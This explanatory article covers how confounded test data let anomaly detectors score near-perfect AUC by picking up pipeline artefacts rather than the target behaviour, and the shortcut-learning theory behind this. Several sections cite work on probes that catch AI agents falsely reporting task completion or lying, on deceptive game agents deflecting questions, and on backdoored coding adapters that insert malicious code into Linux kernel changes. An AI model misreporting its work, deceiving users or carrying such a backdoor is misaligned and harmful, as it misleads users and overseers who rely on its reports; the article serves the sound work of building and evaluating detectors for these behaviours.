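# Confounded data in anomaly detection: when a perfect score reflects how the samples were made

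## What a detection score measures

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations outside a normal pattern, such as a fraudulent card payment or an intruder's traffic on a company network. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Researchers now apply related methods to AI systems, for example to catch answers in which a language model deceives its user, or to find models that someone has tampered with.

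To test a detector, its builder needs bad samples, which have the property the detector is meant to find (the target behaviour), and clean samples, which lack it. Bad samples are usually scarce, so builders often make their own, using a process (the pipeline) that may differ from the one that produced the clean samples. A pipeline leaves artefacts in its samples, which are traces that would be there even without the target behaviour. When an artefact correlates with the label (bad or clean), the data are confounded, a term the next section defines exactly. A detector can then get an excellent score without picking up anything about the behaviour.

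### Scores, thresholds and the area under the curve

A detector gives each sample a numerical score, which should be higher the more likely the sample is to be bad. The user picks a threshold, and every sample that scores at or above it raises an alarm. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad samples that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom.

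Suppose that four bad samples score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Bad samples caught | Clean samples flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

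The area under this curve, the AUC (some papers write AUROC), summarizes the table in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad sample scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Four bad and five clean samples make 20 pairs. The bad samples at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five clean ones, which gives 10. The one at 0.6 scores above all but the clean sample at 0.7, which adds 4. The one at 0.4 scores above three, ties with one and scores below one, which adds 3.5. The total is 17.5 out of 20, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

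Only the order of the scores enters this count, as lecture slides from LMU, the university in Munich, point out. An AUC of 1.000 therefore means that the lowest-scoring bad sample still outranks the highest-scoring clean one, and it means nothing more. The figure carries no information about which feature of the samples produced the order. If every bad recording in a test set came from a microphone with a faint hiss, and no clean one did, a detector that measured hiss would reach 1.000. (With few samples, luck can do it too: random scores would put four bad samples above five clean ones about once in 126 tries.)

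AUC is less sensitive than the F1-score and average precision, two other popular measures, to the share of anomalies in the test set. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, kept a detector's training data fixed and added more and more anomalies to the test set. The F1-score and average precision improved, although the detector was no better than before. Both depend on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which rises when anomalies make up more of the test set. AUC avoids most of this effect because it compares anomalies with clean samples pair by pair, and Fourure and colleagues recommend it for that reason. But this does not protect AUC from flaws in how the anomalies were made.

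AUC can also hide poor performance at the low false-positive rates that matter most, because it averages over every rate, including those no user would accept. The best-known statement of this complaint comes from privacy research, where a "membership inference attack" tries to guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examines a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on a record is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. But among the 1% of records it ranked as most likely members, only 48% were members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

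Their remedy was to report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. This means setting the threshold so that only a stated share of clean samples raises an alarm, then measuring the share of bad samples it catches. In the example above, the TPR is 0.50 at an FPR of zero and 0.75 at an FPR of 0.20. With five clean samples, 0.20 is the lowest measurable FPR above zero, and measuring an FPR of 0.1% takes at least a thousand clean samples. Membership inference research has largely adopted this practice. *LeakBoost* (2026), an attack paper, follows it as the field's convention and reports the ordinary AUC only as a supplement.

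### Training on both classes, or on clean data alone

There are two broad kinds of detector, and confounded data mislead them in different ways. A supervised detector is trained on labelled samples of both classes until it scores bad samples high and clean ones low. It can use any consistent difference between the two groups to do this, so if the artefact is such a difference, the detector can learn to rely on it.

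The other kind trains on clean data alone. Ruff and colleagues call unsupervised methods the predominant approach in the field, because labelled anomalies often don't exist, and the few that do rarely cover all the forms an anomaly can take. So the builder fits a model of what is normal and scores each new sample by how far it departs from that. In the review's notation, $p^+(x)$ is the probability density of normal data at the point $x$, and the anomalies are the points where it falls to some threshold $\tau$ or below:

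$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

This definition doesn't refer to fraud, deceit or any other target behaviour, so a clean-only detector flags whatever is unusual. Ruff and colleagues warn that the approach has problems when the normal data themselves change, such as when the lighting changes or the recording devices come from different manufacturers. Confounded data can also distort the detector's test results, even though it was trained without bad samples and can't have learned the artefact from them. An artefact that appears only in the bad samples of a test set is itself a departure from normal, and it can raise their scores whether or not the target behaviour is present. The fault is then entirely in the test set, because the detector is working as designed.

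Direct evidence shows that clean-only detectors go wrong in this general way. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) is named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language. The study identified the pixels that drove each detector's decisions and compared them with hand-made annotations of the actual anomaly. Every model was right for the wrong reasons in at least some cases, and the way this happened differed from model to model.

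### Probes, adapters and backdoors

Much of the evidence in later sections comes from detectors aimed at language models, and it relies on three further terms.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a diagnostic tool, which researchers used to find out what information was present at each layer of a model. Probes have since become safety monitors, partly because they reuse numbers the model already computes and so require far less computation than having a second language model read all the text. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes safety monitoring as a common use of probes in production.

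A probe with a high AUC can still have a low TPR when the FPR is fixed at a low value. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents report truthfully on the tasks they have carried out. The team replayed transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic-regression probe on its activations to recognise false claims. On 37 runs by Gemini models with a false claim and 295 without, the probe reached an AUC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. These figures probably overstate the probe's performance, because the false-alarm rate counts single turns while the catches count whole runs. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm is likely to be higher than the stated rate.

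An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the model's own weights. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In an example from the software company Red Hat (2026), the base model has half a billion parameters and takes up about 1 GB, while the adapter has 8.8 million parameters and takes up about 35 MB. Adapters this small take little compute to train and are easy to share.

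They are also a convenient way to deliver a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a kind of task. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models for which the trigger was a request to change the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Given such a request, the models put malicious code into every output. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics card.

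Someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may never see the behaviour, so some detectors examine the weights instead of the outputs. The detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) computes five statistics from an adapter's weights and never runs the model. Its test set held 400 clean adapters and 100 with a backdoor. Each sample is an entire trained adapter, so artefacts could come from many parts of its pipeline, including the training data, the learning rate, the number of steps and anything else that differed between training runs.

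### A perfect score that fell to 0.92

*I built a detector that hit 100% accuracy*, a self-published account by the self-taught developer MxGuru, describes an anomaly detector that scored an AUC of 1.000, catching every bad sample with no false alarms. MxGuru suspected a mistake and found that the bad samples had gone through a different training procedure from the clean ones, which left a trace unrelated to the behaviour being tested. When MxGuru rebuilt the bad samples to differ from the clean ones only in that behaviour, the AUC fell to about 0.92.

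A further test, discussed in a later section, checked whether the bad samples actually showed the behaviour. One whole class of them did not, because their training had failed without any visible sign. MxGuru had been about to conclude that the detector missed the behaviour in those samples.

The post includes no code, data or sample sizes. It doesn't say what the behaviour was, what the fingerprint consisted of, or even what a sample was, though it calls the samples "trained", which suggests models or adapters. The case therefore illustrates the fault but doesn't show how common or how large it is. Rebuilding the samples removes only the differences that their maker thought of, and others may remain, so MxGuru goes too far in saying that the second score, 0.92, was real because it "could only be measuring" the behaviour. The post also doesn't make clear whether the 0.92 includes the samples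 that never acquired the behaviour. If it does, they may have lowered the score through no fault of the detector.

The missing sample sizes also matter. By the usual approximation, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of roughly 0.07 with ten samples of each kind and roughly 0.02 with a hundred. MxGuru's follow-up about a different project, *I killed six of my own results in one night*, reports results that looked good on 50 samples and collapsed on 100. The same post describes a second instance of the original fault. In a home-made security benchmark, 85% of the "attacks" contained the attacking model's task prompt, which had leaked into the text, and the headline figure had been measuring that leak. MxGuru found this by reading the transcripts.

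### Why a held-out test set does not reveal the fault

The standard precaution in machine learning is to set some samples aside at random, train the detector on the rest, and score it only on the samples set aside. This works well against memorisation, because a detector that has only stored its training samples will do badly on new ones.

Testing on randomly held-out samples does not correct for confounded data. Suppose a dataset has 200 bad samples from one pipeline and 200 clean samples from another, and the first pipeline leaves a stray space at the end of every text. A random fifth held out for testing will contain about 40 bad samples, all with the trailing space, and about 40 clean samples, all without it. The rule "flag a trailing space" therefore scores an AUC of 1.000 on both the training and held-out samples. A different random split gives the same result, and so do ten times as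 many samples from the same two pipelines. The extra samples narrow the error bar, but the score still doesn't measure whether the rule detects the behaviour that makes a sample bad.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and label, because it had learned to go by position. A score on test pictures generated the same way as the training pictures could not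 have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

Testing on a dataset that someone else collected is a stronger check, but only if that dataset does not contain the same artefacts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined this for models that answer questions from a passage of text. The study trained a new model on each of several datasets that researchers use as independent tests for models trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. Most of the new models relied on SQuAD's known shortcuts about as much as a SQuAD-trained model did, or more. Of the two exceptions, one still relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts examined and the other on four. A model that had learned those shortcuts from SQuAD could therefore use them to do well on the supposedly independent tests.

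## Confounding, and what it is not

Data are confounded when an artefact correlates with the bad or clean label, so that nobody can attribute a detector's score to the target behaviour. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Here the confounder is the pipeline, which produces both the behaviour and the artefact. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

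Confounding is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a property of a detector. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, similarly distinguishes the attributes that correlate misleadingly with the label from the subset that a trained model relies on. A detector trained on confounded data could in principle ignore the artefact, but training usually favours using it, for reasons given in the next section.

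### Splitting the ideal score in two

Let $Y$ be 1 for a bad sample and 0 for a clean one. Suppose each sample consists of an artefact $A$ and some evidence $B$ that the target behaviour left behind. A classical result in statistics is that no score ranks samples better than the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sample is among bad samples than among clean ones. Its logarithm splits into two terms:

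$$\log\frac{p(A,B\mid Y=1)}{p(A,B\mid Y=0)}=\log\frac{p(A\mid Y=1)}{p(A\mid Y=0)}+\log\frac{p(B\mid A,Y=1)}{p(B\mid A,Y=0)}$$

This is the rule $p(A,B)=p(A)\,p(B\mid A)$ applied to the numerator and the denominator. The term in $A$ alone, the artefact term, measures how strongly the artefact points to the bad class. It is zero if the artefact is equally common in both classes, which is the purpose of matching samples. The other term, the behaviour term, measures how strongly the evidence points to the bad class among samples with the same value of $A$. A high AUC can come from either term.

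In the extreme case, every bad sample has the artefact and no clean sample does. The artefact term is then infinite, and nobody can estimate the behaviour term, because there are no clean samples with the artefact to compare with the bad ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles that comes close to this case. The real articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article also has a subject label, and no subject label appears in both classes. A classifier given only the subject label got an F1-score of 1.000.

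A practical weakness of the split is that someone has to decide what goes into $A$. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) makes a similar division between a direct association of features with the label and an indirect one through known confounders, and notes that the direct part may also include unmeasured confounders. Likewise, any artefact the builder overlooks ends up in $B$ and is mistaken for evidence of the behaviour.

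### A worked example

Suppose 98% of the bad samples and 2% of the clean ones carry an artefact. The artefact term, in natural logarithms, is then $\log(0.98/0.02)=\log 49\approx 3.89$ for a sample with the artefact and $-3.89$ for one without.

The artefact alone gives an AUC of 0.98. The bad sample has the artefact and the clean one doesn't in $0.98\times0.98=0.9604$ of pairs. The two samples tie in another $2\times0.98\times0.02=0.0392$, and ties count half, so the total is $0.9604+0.0196=0.98$.

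The behavioural evidence is much weaker. Let $B$ be a normally distributed measurement with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for clean samples and 1 for bad ones, whether or not the artefact is present. The behaviour term is then $B-0.5$. The difference in $B$ between a random bad sample and a random clean one has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the AUC from this evidence alone is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)\approx0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

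The ideal detector adds the two terms, and its score is $\pm3.89+B-0.5$. Its AUC comes from four kinds of pair:

| Bad sample | Clean sample | Share of pairs | Chance that the bad one scores higher | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has artefact | lacks it | 0.9604 | almost 1 | 0.9604 |
| has artefact | has it | 0.0196 | 0.76 | 0.0149 |
| lacks artefact | lacks it | 0.0196 | 0.76 | 0.0149 |
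| lacks artefact | has it | 0.0004 | almost 0 | 0.0000 |

The contributions add up to 0.99. Holding the artefact constant leaves only the pairs in the two middle rows, which give an AUC of 0.76. So real evidence of the behaviour, which gives 0.76 by itself, added only 0.01 to the score from the artefact alone.

With the threshold at a log ratio of 0, where a sample is equally probable under either class, the detector catches about 98% of the bad samples in the original data, with 2% false alarms. New bad samples that show the same behaviour but lack the artefact would score $-3.89+B-0.5$, so $B$ would have to exceed 4.39 to raise an alarm. That is 3.39 standard deviations above the mean of $B$ for bad samples, so the detector would catch about 0.03% of the new ones.

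A detector that used only $B$, with its threshold set for the same 2% of false alarms, would catch about 15% of these new samples. That is poor, but it is hundreds of times better than the detector with the near-perfect score, which also raises a false alarm on 99.97% of clean samples that carry the artefact.

Most of this failure does not show up in the AUC. The new bad samples still get an AUC of about 0.745 against the original clean samples, because the ideal detector still uses $B$ to rank samples that lack the artefact. However, its threshold is now useless. A detector that never learned to use $B$ would do even worse.

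### Other faults that produce misleading scores

People sometimes confuse confounding with other faults that inflate or distort a score. Testing on fresh samples from the same two pipelines can help distinguish them, because a score that comes from confounding stays high, as in the earlier example of the trailing space.

Overfitting fails this test because an overfitted detector has fitted accidents of its training samples that fresh samples don't share. The same holds when a builder tries many versions of a detector and reports the one that did best on the test set. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 datasets of ordinary tabular data. Choosing among model configurations by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the best random seed raised it by 0.045. Both gains are smaller than the 0.23 that the artefact added in the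 example above, though that example is invented and a real artefact can be weaker.

Duplicates shared by the training and test sets let a detector score well by memorizing them. They can add more than 0.07 to the AUC in Roth's most extreme settings. The news collection has both duplicates and confounding, and Verma addressed them one at a time. Under a simple random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing duplicates lowered a text classifier's F1-score from 0.9935 to 0.9865. Also removing the name "Reuters", which appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, lowered it to 0.9814. Removing duplicates completely solves the duplicate problem, but removing "Reuters" did not eliminate the confounding, because the two groups of publishers differ throughout in house style.

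Target leakage is closer to confounding, and some authors treat artefacts as a form of it. Strictly, target leakage means that a feature contains the answer. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) simulated patients whose features were mostly noise, and a classifier got an AUC of 0.54. Adding a feature computed from the labels raised the AUC to 0.92, even though the split between training and test patients was sound and unchanged. Such a feature can't exist for a new patient, whose label isn't known yet, whereas artefacts such as file size and format are present in new files too.

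Label errors usually lower a score. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector that recognises the behaviour perfectly will be marked wrong on those samples and get an AUC of about 0.95. But an artefact depends on how the sample was made, so it matches the label even where the label is wrong. In MxGuru's project, for example, a detector relying on the trace of the training procedure could still flag the bad samples that never acquired the behaviour, and get credit for it. So when the builder knows that some labels are wrong, a perfect score on a held-out set is a reason for suspicion.

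Distribution shift means that the data a detector is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Confounding can occur without shift, and it does not lower the score as long as the data don't shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the case where both occur, in which the relevant features keep the same distribution within each class but the distribution of the spurious features changes. In the worked example, $B$ stayed the same among bad samples, while the share of them carrying the artefact dropped from 98% to zero.

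But a drop in performance after a shift doesn't prove that the detector had been using an artefact. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise lies in one dataset and applied them to another, where false alarms could rise to impractical levels. The same rise would result if the probes had picked up artefacts of the first dataset or if the lies in the second left different traces in the model's activations.

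A change in the proportion of bad samples can also lower some scores, independently of either explanation. When Verma trained a classifier on some news topics and tested it on others, the F1-score fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The share of fake articles had dropped from 46% to 12%, and restoring it by resampling raised the F1-score to 0.94. Average precision fell by five points, and Verma treats the whole drop as a real loss of discrimination. That probably overstates the loss, since average precision also falls when bad samples become rarer.

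Finally, a perfect score may be luck if there are very few clean samples. Measurement $B$ from the example has a true AUC of 0.76, but with ten bad samples and one clean sample, its AUC comes out as exactly 1.000 about 32% of the time. With three clean samples, this happens about 7% of the time. Luck can be detected by testing more samples. It should also show up as a wide error bar, but Roth found that 95% confidence intervals computed in a common way from cross-validation (repeated splitting of one dataset) contained the right value only 55% of the time.

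### Which features count as artefacts

*UNMASK* defines an artefact as an attribute that changes the probability of a label. Good evidence of the behaviour changes that probability too, and the correlation looks the same in the dataset. The definition also has to specify where the feature comes from to separate the two.

Varying the behaviour and the pipeline one at a time shows which of them a feature depends on. The first test switches the behaviour on and off with the pipeline fixed, and the second changes the pipeline with the behaviour fixed. A feature that changes only in the second test is an artefact. If it changes in the first, that difference is evidence of the behaviour, and it is the only difference that counts as evidence when the feature changes in both.

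Length is a good test of this criterion, because deceptive answers often differ in length from truthful ones. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) reports a corpus of statements written by people in which the deceptive ones averaged 145 words and the truthful ones 132. *RogueAI* (2026) found the opposite in a game where a human player questions AI agents. The deceptive agent tended to give shorter answers and asked three times as many questions back, which fits a strategy of deflection. Since the direction changes with the setting, a detector that learned "longer means deceptive" from one setting could do worse than chance in the other.

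Neither comparison settles whether length is an artefact. If liars write more because they have to invent supporting detail, lies will be longer than truthful answers given under identical instructions, and length is legitimate evidence. It is weak evidence, because the difference among human writers is so small that length alone would give an AUC of about 0.55. If the deceptive answers are longer because their prompt called for an elaborate story, truthful answers will be just as long when their prompt calls for equal elaboration, and length is an artefact.

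*Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how classifiers find concepts in a network's activations, uses a stricter rule. It calls a feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Length would fail that test even if lying does make answers longer, because a lie can also be short. The same rule would exclude fever as a sign of influenza. This seems too strict for a detector, because much useful evidence consists of effects that a behaviour usually, but not always, produces. The rule is still a useful reminder that such evidence will miss some cases.

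A control for one artefact can also easily leave another in place. In *Rift*, a small single-author preprint, Nyoma (2026) reports that lying raises residual rank, a statistic of a language model's activations. The prompts that made the model lie were longer than the plain questions it answered honestly, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to equal length. On 20 geography facts, the statistic still separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 1.000. Nyoma concludes that the gap "is about deception, not length".

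The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Padding raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the lies' 0.238, so length did have an effect even though the AUC did not change. The lie prompts also differed from the honest ones by telling the model to play a role in a story. Nyoma acknowledges that a related probe may have learned to recognise this template. Keeping the role-play but asking for a true answer within it would vary the behaviour alone.

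Detectors that examine a model's weights raise harder cases. Suppose that installing a backdoor always increases the weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size. To test whether the backdoor itself causes the increase, a builder could train two models with the same settings and the same amount of data, one on examples that install the backdoor and one on examples that teach a harmless new habit. If only the backdoored model's norm grows, the norm is evidence of the backdoor, even if indirect. If both norms grow equally, the growth reflects that a model has learned something extra, and a detector based on it will flag harmless models too.

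In practice, "always" would mean "in every training recipe anyone has tried". An attacker might get a working backdoor without the larger norm by penalising large weights during training. The norm would then be easy to evade, a serious weakness in a security tool. It still wouldn't be an artefact in the earlier experiments, because there it did follow the behaviour.

Suppose the builder trained the bad models for one epoch (one pass through the training data) longer than the clean ones. A clean model given the extra epoch would show the same trace, so the trace comes from the pipeline, not the backdoor. This is true even if the backdoor needs the extra epoch to take hold. The builder then can't train the bad models for less time, but can train the clean ones for longer, and the trace will no longer separate the two.

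### Is a shortcut harmless if it works?

One might object that it doesn't matter how a detector catches bad samples, so if the artefact picks out 98% of them, the detector may as well use it.

This is reasonable as long as the real cases come from the same pipeline as the test cases. In the worked example, the detector catches nearly every bad sample with the artefact and almost none without it, so its catch rate in use is close to the share of real cases that carry the artefact. The test score contains no information about that share.

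*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates misleading correlations that exist in the world from those created by sampling. Waterbirds live near water, so photographs of them usually show it, and a classifier that relies on the background will often be right about new photographs too. But if all the waterbird photographs in a dataset carry one photographer's signature, the signature won't help a classifier identify waterbirds in anyone else's photographs. Differences between a builder's two pipelines usually create this second kind of correlation.

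Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained a classifier to predict pneumonia in a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays. They used only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, without using the images themselves. In cross-validation within the training images, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two classes) of 0.992. On the collection's official test images it scored 0.496, about the 0.5 expected from guessing. A separate classifier could tell the training images from the test images better than chance, with an AUC of 0.697, but Vangala and colleagues could not identify the source of the difference. Their experiment doesn't prove that any published pneumonia detector relies on file properties, but one that did would score very well on a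 random sample of the training images.

Verma ran a comparable test by applying the news classifiers to LIAR, a separate collection of political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Their AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.54 and 0.57. The statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so the change of format may explain some of the drop. Still, none of the classifiers did better than always guessing the more common class.

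The objection is weaker for anomaly detection than it first seems, because builders usually make their own bad samples when real ones are scarce. The real cases will then, almost by definition, come from someone else's pipeline. An opponent, if there is one, may also remove the artefact deliberately and would lose nothing by doing so, since the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

One exception is when a single criminal group produces most of the fraud a bank sees and its software leaves a recognisable mark. The bank may sensibly look for that mark, but the result is a detector for that group's software, and the bank will need another one when the group changes its tools.

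## Why a detector takes the easier feature

The ideal detector in the worked example above relied mostly on the artefact, but it still used the behavioural evidence to rank samples that matched on the artefact. A detector trained with the usual methods may rely almost entirely on the artefact, even when the behavioural evidence is the better predictor.

### How a large margin stops learning

Most probes and neural classifiers learn by gradient descent on the logistic loss, also called log-loss or cross-entropy. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a bad sample and $-1$ for a clean one, and let $f(x)$ be the detector's score. The margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the detector classifies the sample correctly, and it grows with the detector's confidence. The loss on the sample is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. For a linear detector, one training step on that sample changes the weight of feature $j$ by

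$$\Delta w_j=\eta\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\cdot y\,x_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The middle factor depends only on the margin, so it scales the update for every feature alike.

| Margin | Loss | Factor $1/(1+e^m)$ | Compared with margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | about 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | about 1/75 |

Once the artefact alone has given a sample a margin of 5, the sample moves the weight on the behavioural feature 75 times less than it did at the start, although the behaviour is just as visible in it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a small network that separates two groups of points in a plane. In one arrangement, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that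 a straight line could separate the groups, it used only the horizontal position.

Samples that break the pattern help the detector keep learning about the behaviour. In the worked example, the artefact was present in 98% of bad samples and 2% of clean ones. Once the detector has learned the artefact at its ideal weight, samples that fit the pattern have a margin of 3.89 and a factor of 0.02, while the exceptions have a margin of $-3.89$ and a factor of 0.98. The average factor is $0.98\times0.02+0.02\times0.98\approx0.039$, compared with 0.5 at the start. Learning about the behaviour is then about 13 times slower, and half of the remaining learning comes from the 2% of samples that are exceptions. With enough data and time, logistic regression would still reach the ideal weights. But if every bad sample has the artefact and no clean one does, there are no exceptions, and the factor shrinks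 towards zero on all samples.

A smaller example shows roughly where training ends up in that case. Suppose two features both match the label every time, with the behavioural one equal to $\pm1$ and the artefact equal to $\pm3$. If training starts from zero weights, each step changes the artefact's weight three times as much, so the artefact always contributes nine times as much to the score. A new bad sample without the artefact scores $-9+1$, up to a scale factor, and passes as clean even though the behavioural feature correctly marks it as bad.

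Rescaling both features to the same range would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the artefact were spread over nine features of $\pm1$ each, because the artefact would still have the same nine-to-one advantage. This could easily happen with a probe on language-model activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that the preference for a shortcut persists even when it is the less accurate feature. In their data, one feature always matched the label, a shortcut on ten times the scale matched it 90% of the time, and 298 other features were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 samples classified all of them correctly, but it got fewer than 40% right on test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of labels. The model had used the shortcut for the training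 samples where it matched the label and had memorised the other hundred or so from their noise features.

The training loss had fallen to about $10^{-9}$, so slow learning can't fully explain the result. Puli and colleagues attribute it to the kind of rule gradient descent favors. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent approaches the rule with the largest margin for a given total size of weights, and a large-scale feature needs only a small weight to provide margin. They prove that this rule depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut's scale is large enough.

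One remedy is a loss that starts to rise again once a margin passes some threshold, which pushes the model towards equal margins on all samples. A shortcut with exceptions can't provide equal margins, so the model has to use other features. This reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. However, if normal and anomalous samples come from two pipelines that never overlap, an artefact can match the label without exception. Such an artefact does provide equal margins, so the new loss would not discourage the model from using it.

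### Simplicity, availability and predictivity

The idea that networks prefer easy features took shape around 2020. That year, Geirhos and colleagues, whose network sorted stars and moons by position, popularised the term "shortcut learning". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tried to define an easy feature precisely in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature. The simplest features need one piece, a single threshold. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

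Shah and colleagues then trained networks on data with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, all of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled some of them across samples. Shuffling all the complex features did not change the network's accuracy, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. They found the same pattern with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck. Every network relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

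In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was enough to classify only 95% of samples correctly, while any one of the complex features was enough to classify them all. Small networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% on test data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%. A shortcut can therefore lower a detector's score even on test data from the same source as the training data, and a detector with an imperfect score may still rely on a shortcut.

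Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have to build artificial datasets with obvious features because there is no general definition of a feature. Nobody knows how often real behavioural evidence resembles a 7-slab. A trailing space is probably simpler to detect than a lie, but nobody has counted the linear pieces a classifier would need to detect each one.

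*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes the choice in terms of predictivity, which is how well a feature predicts the label, and availability, which is roughly how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. The study varied the two independently and found that deep nonlinear networks depart from the statistically optimal classifier and that availability can outweigh predictivity. In this sense, training makes confounding worse than the likelihood ratio implies, because the ratio reflects only predictivity.

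How closely a feature follows the label and how available it is may be harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability while varying the correlation between a shortcut and the label, and found that a stronger correlation made the shortcut more available. An artefact of two separate pipelines would then both follow the label closely and be more available.

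### What recent work confirms and corrects

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give the most direct support for the gradient argument. In their data, the correct label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, so neither coordinate predicts the label alone. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label in most samples. They analysed a two-layer network trained on the logistic loss and showed that the weight on the shortcut first grows exponentially. The resulting large margins then slow further learning and suppress learning of the correct rule. The trained network correctly classifies almost every sample that fits the shortcut and misclassifies almost every exception. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been about enough to learn the correct rule.

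Their proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. They report preliminary evidence that, if the share stays constant, the network eventually also learns the correct rule in a separate group of neurons, while keeping the shortcut. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where a few exceptions supplied half of the remaining gradient. It also suggests that a modest number of bad samples without the artefact, or clean samples with it, could help more than a much larger number of ordinary samples.

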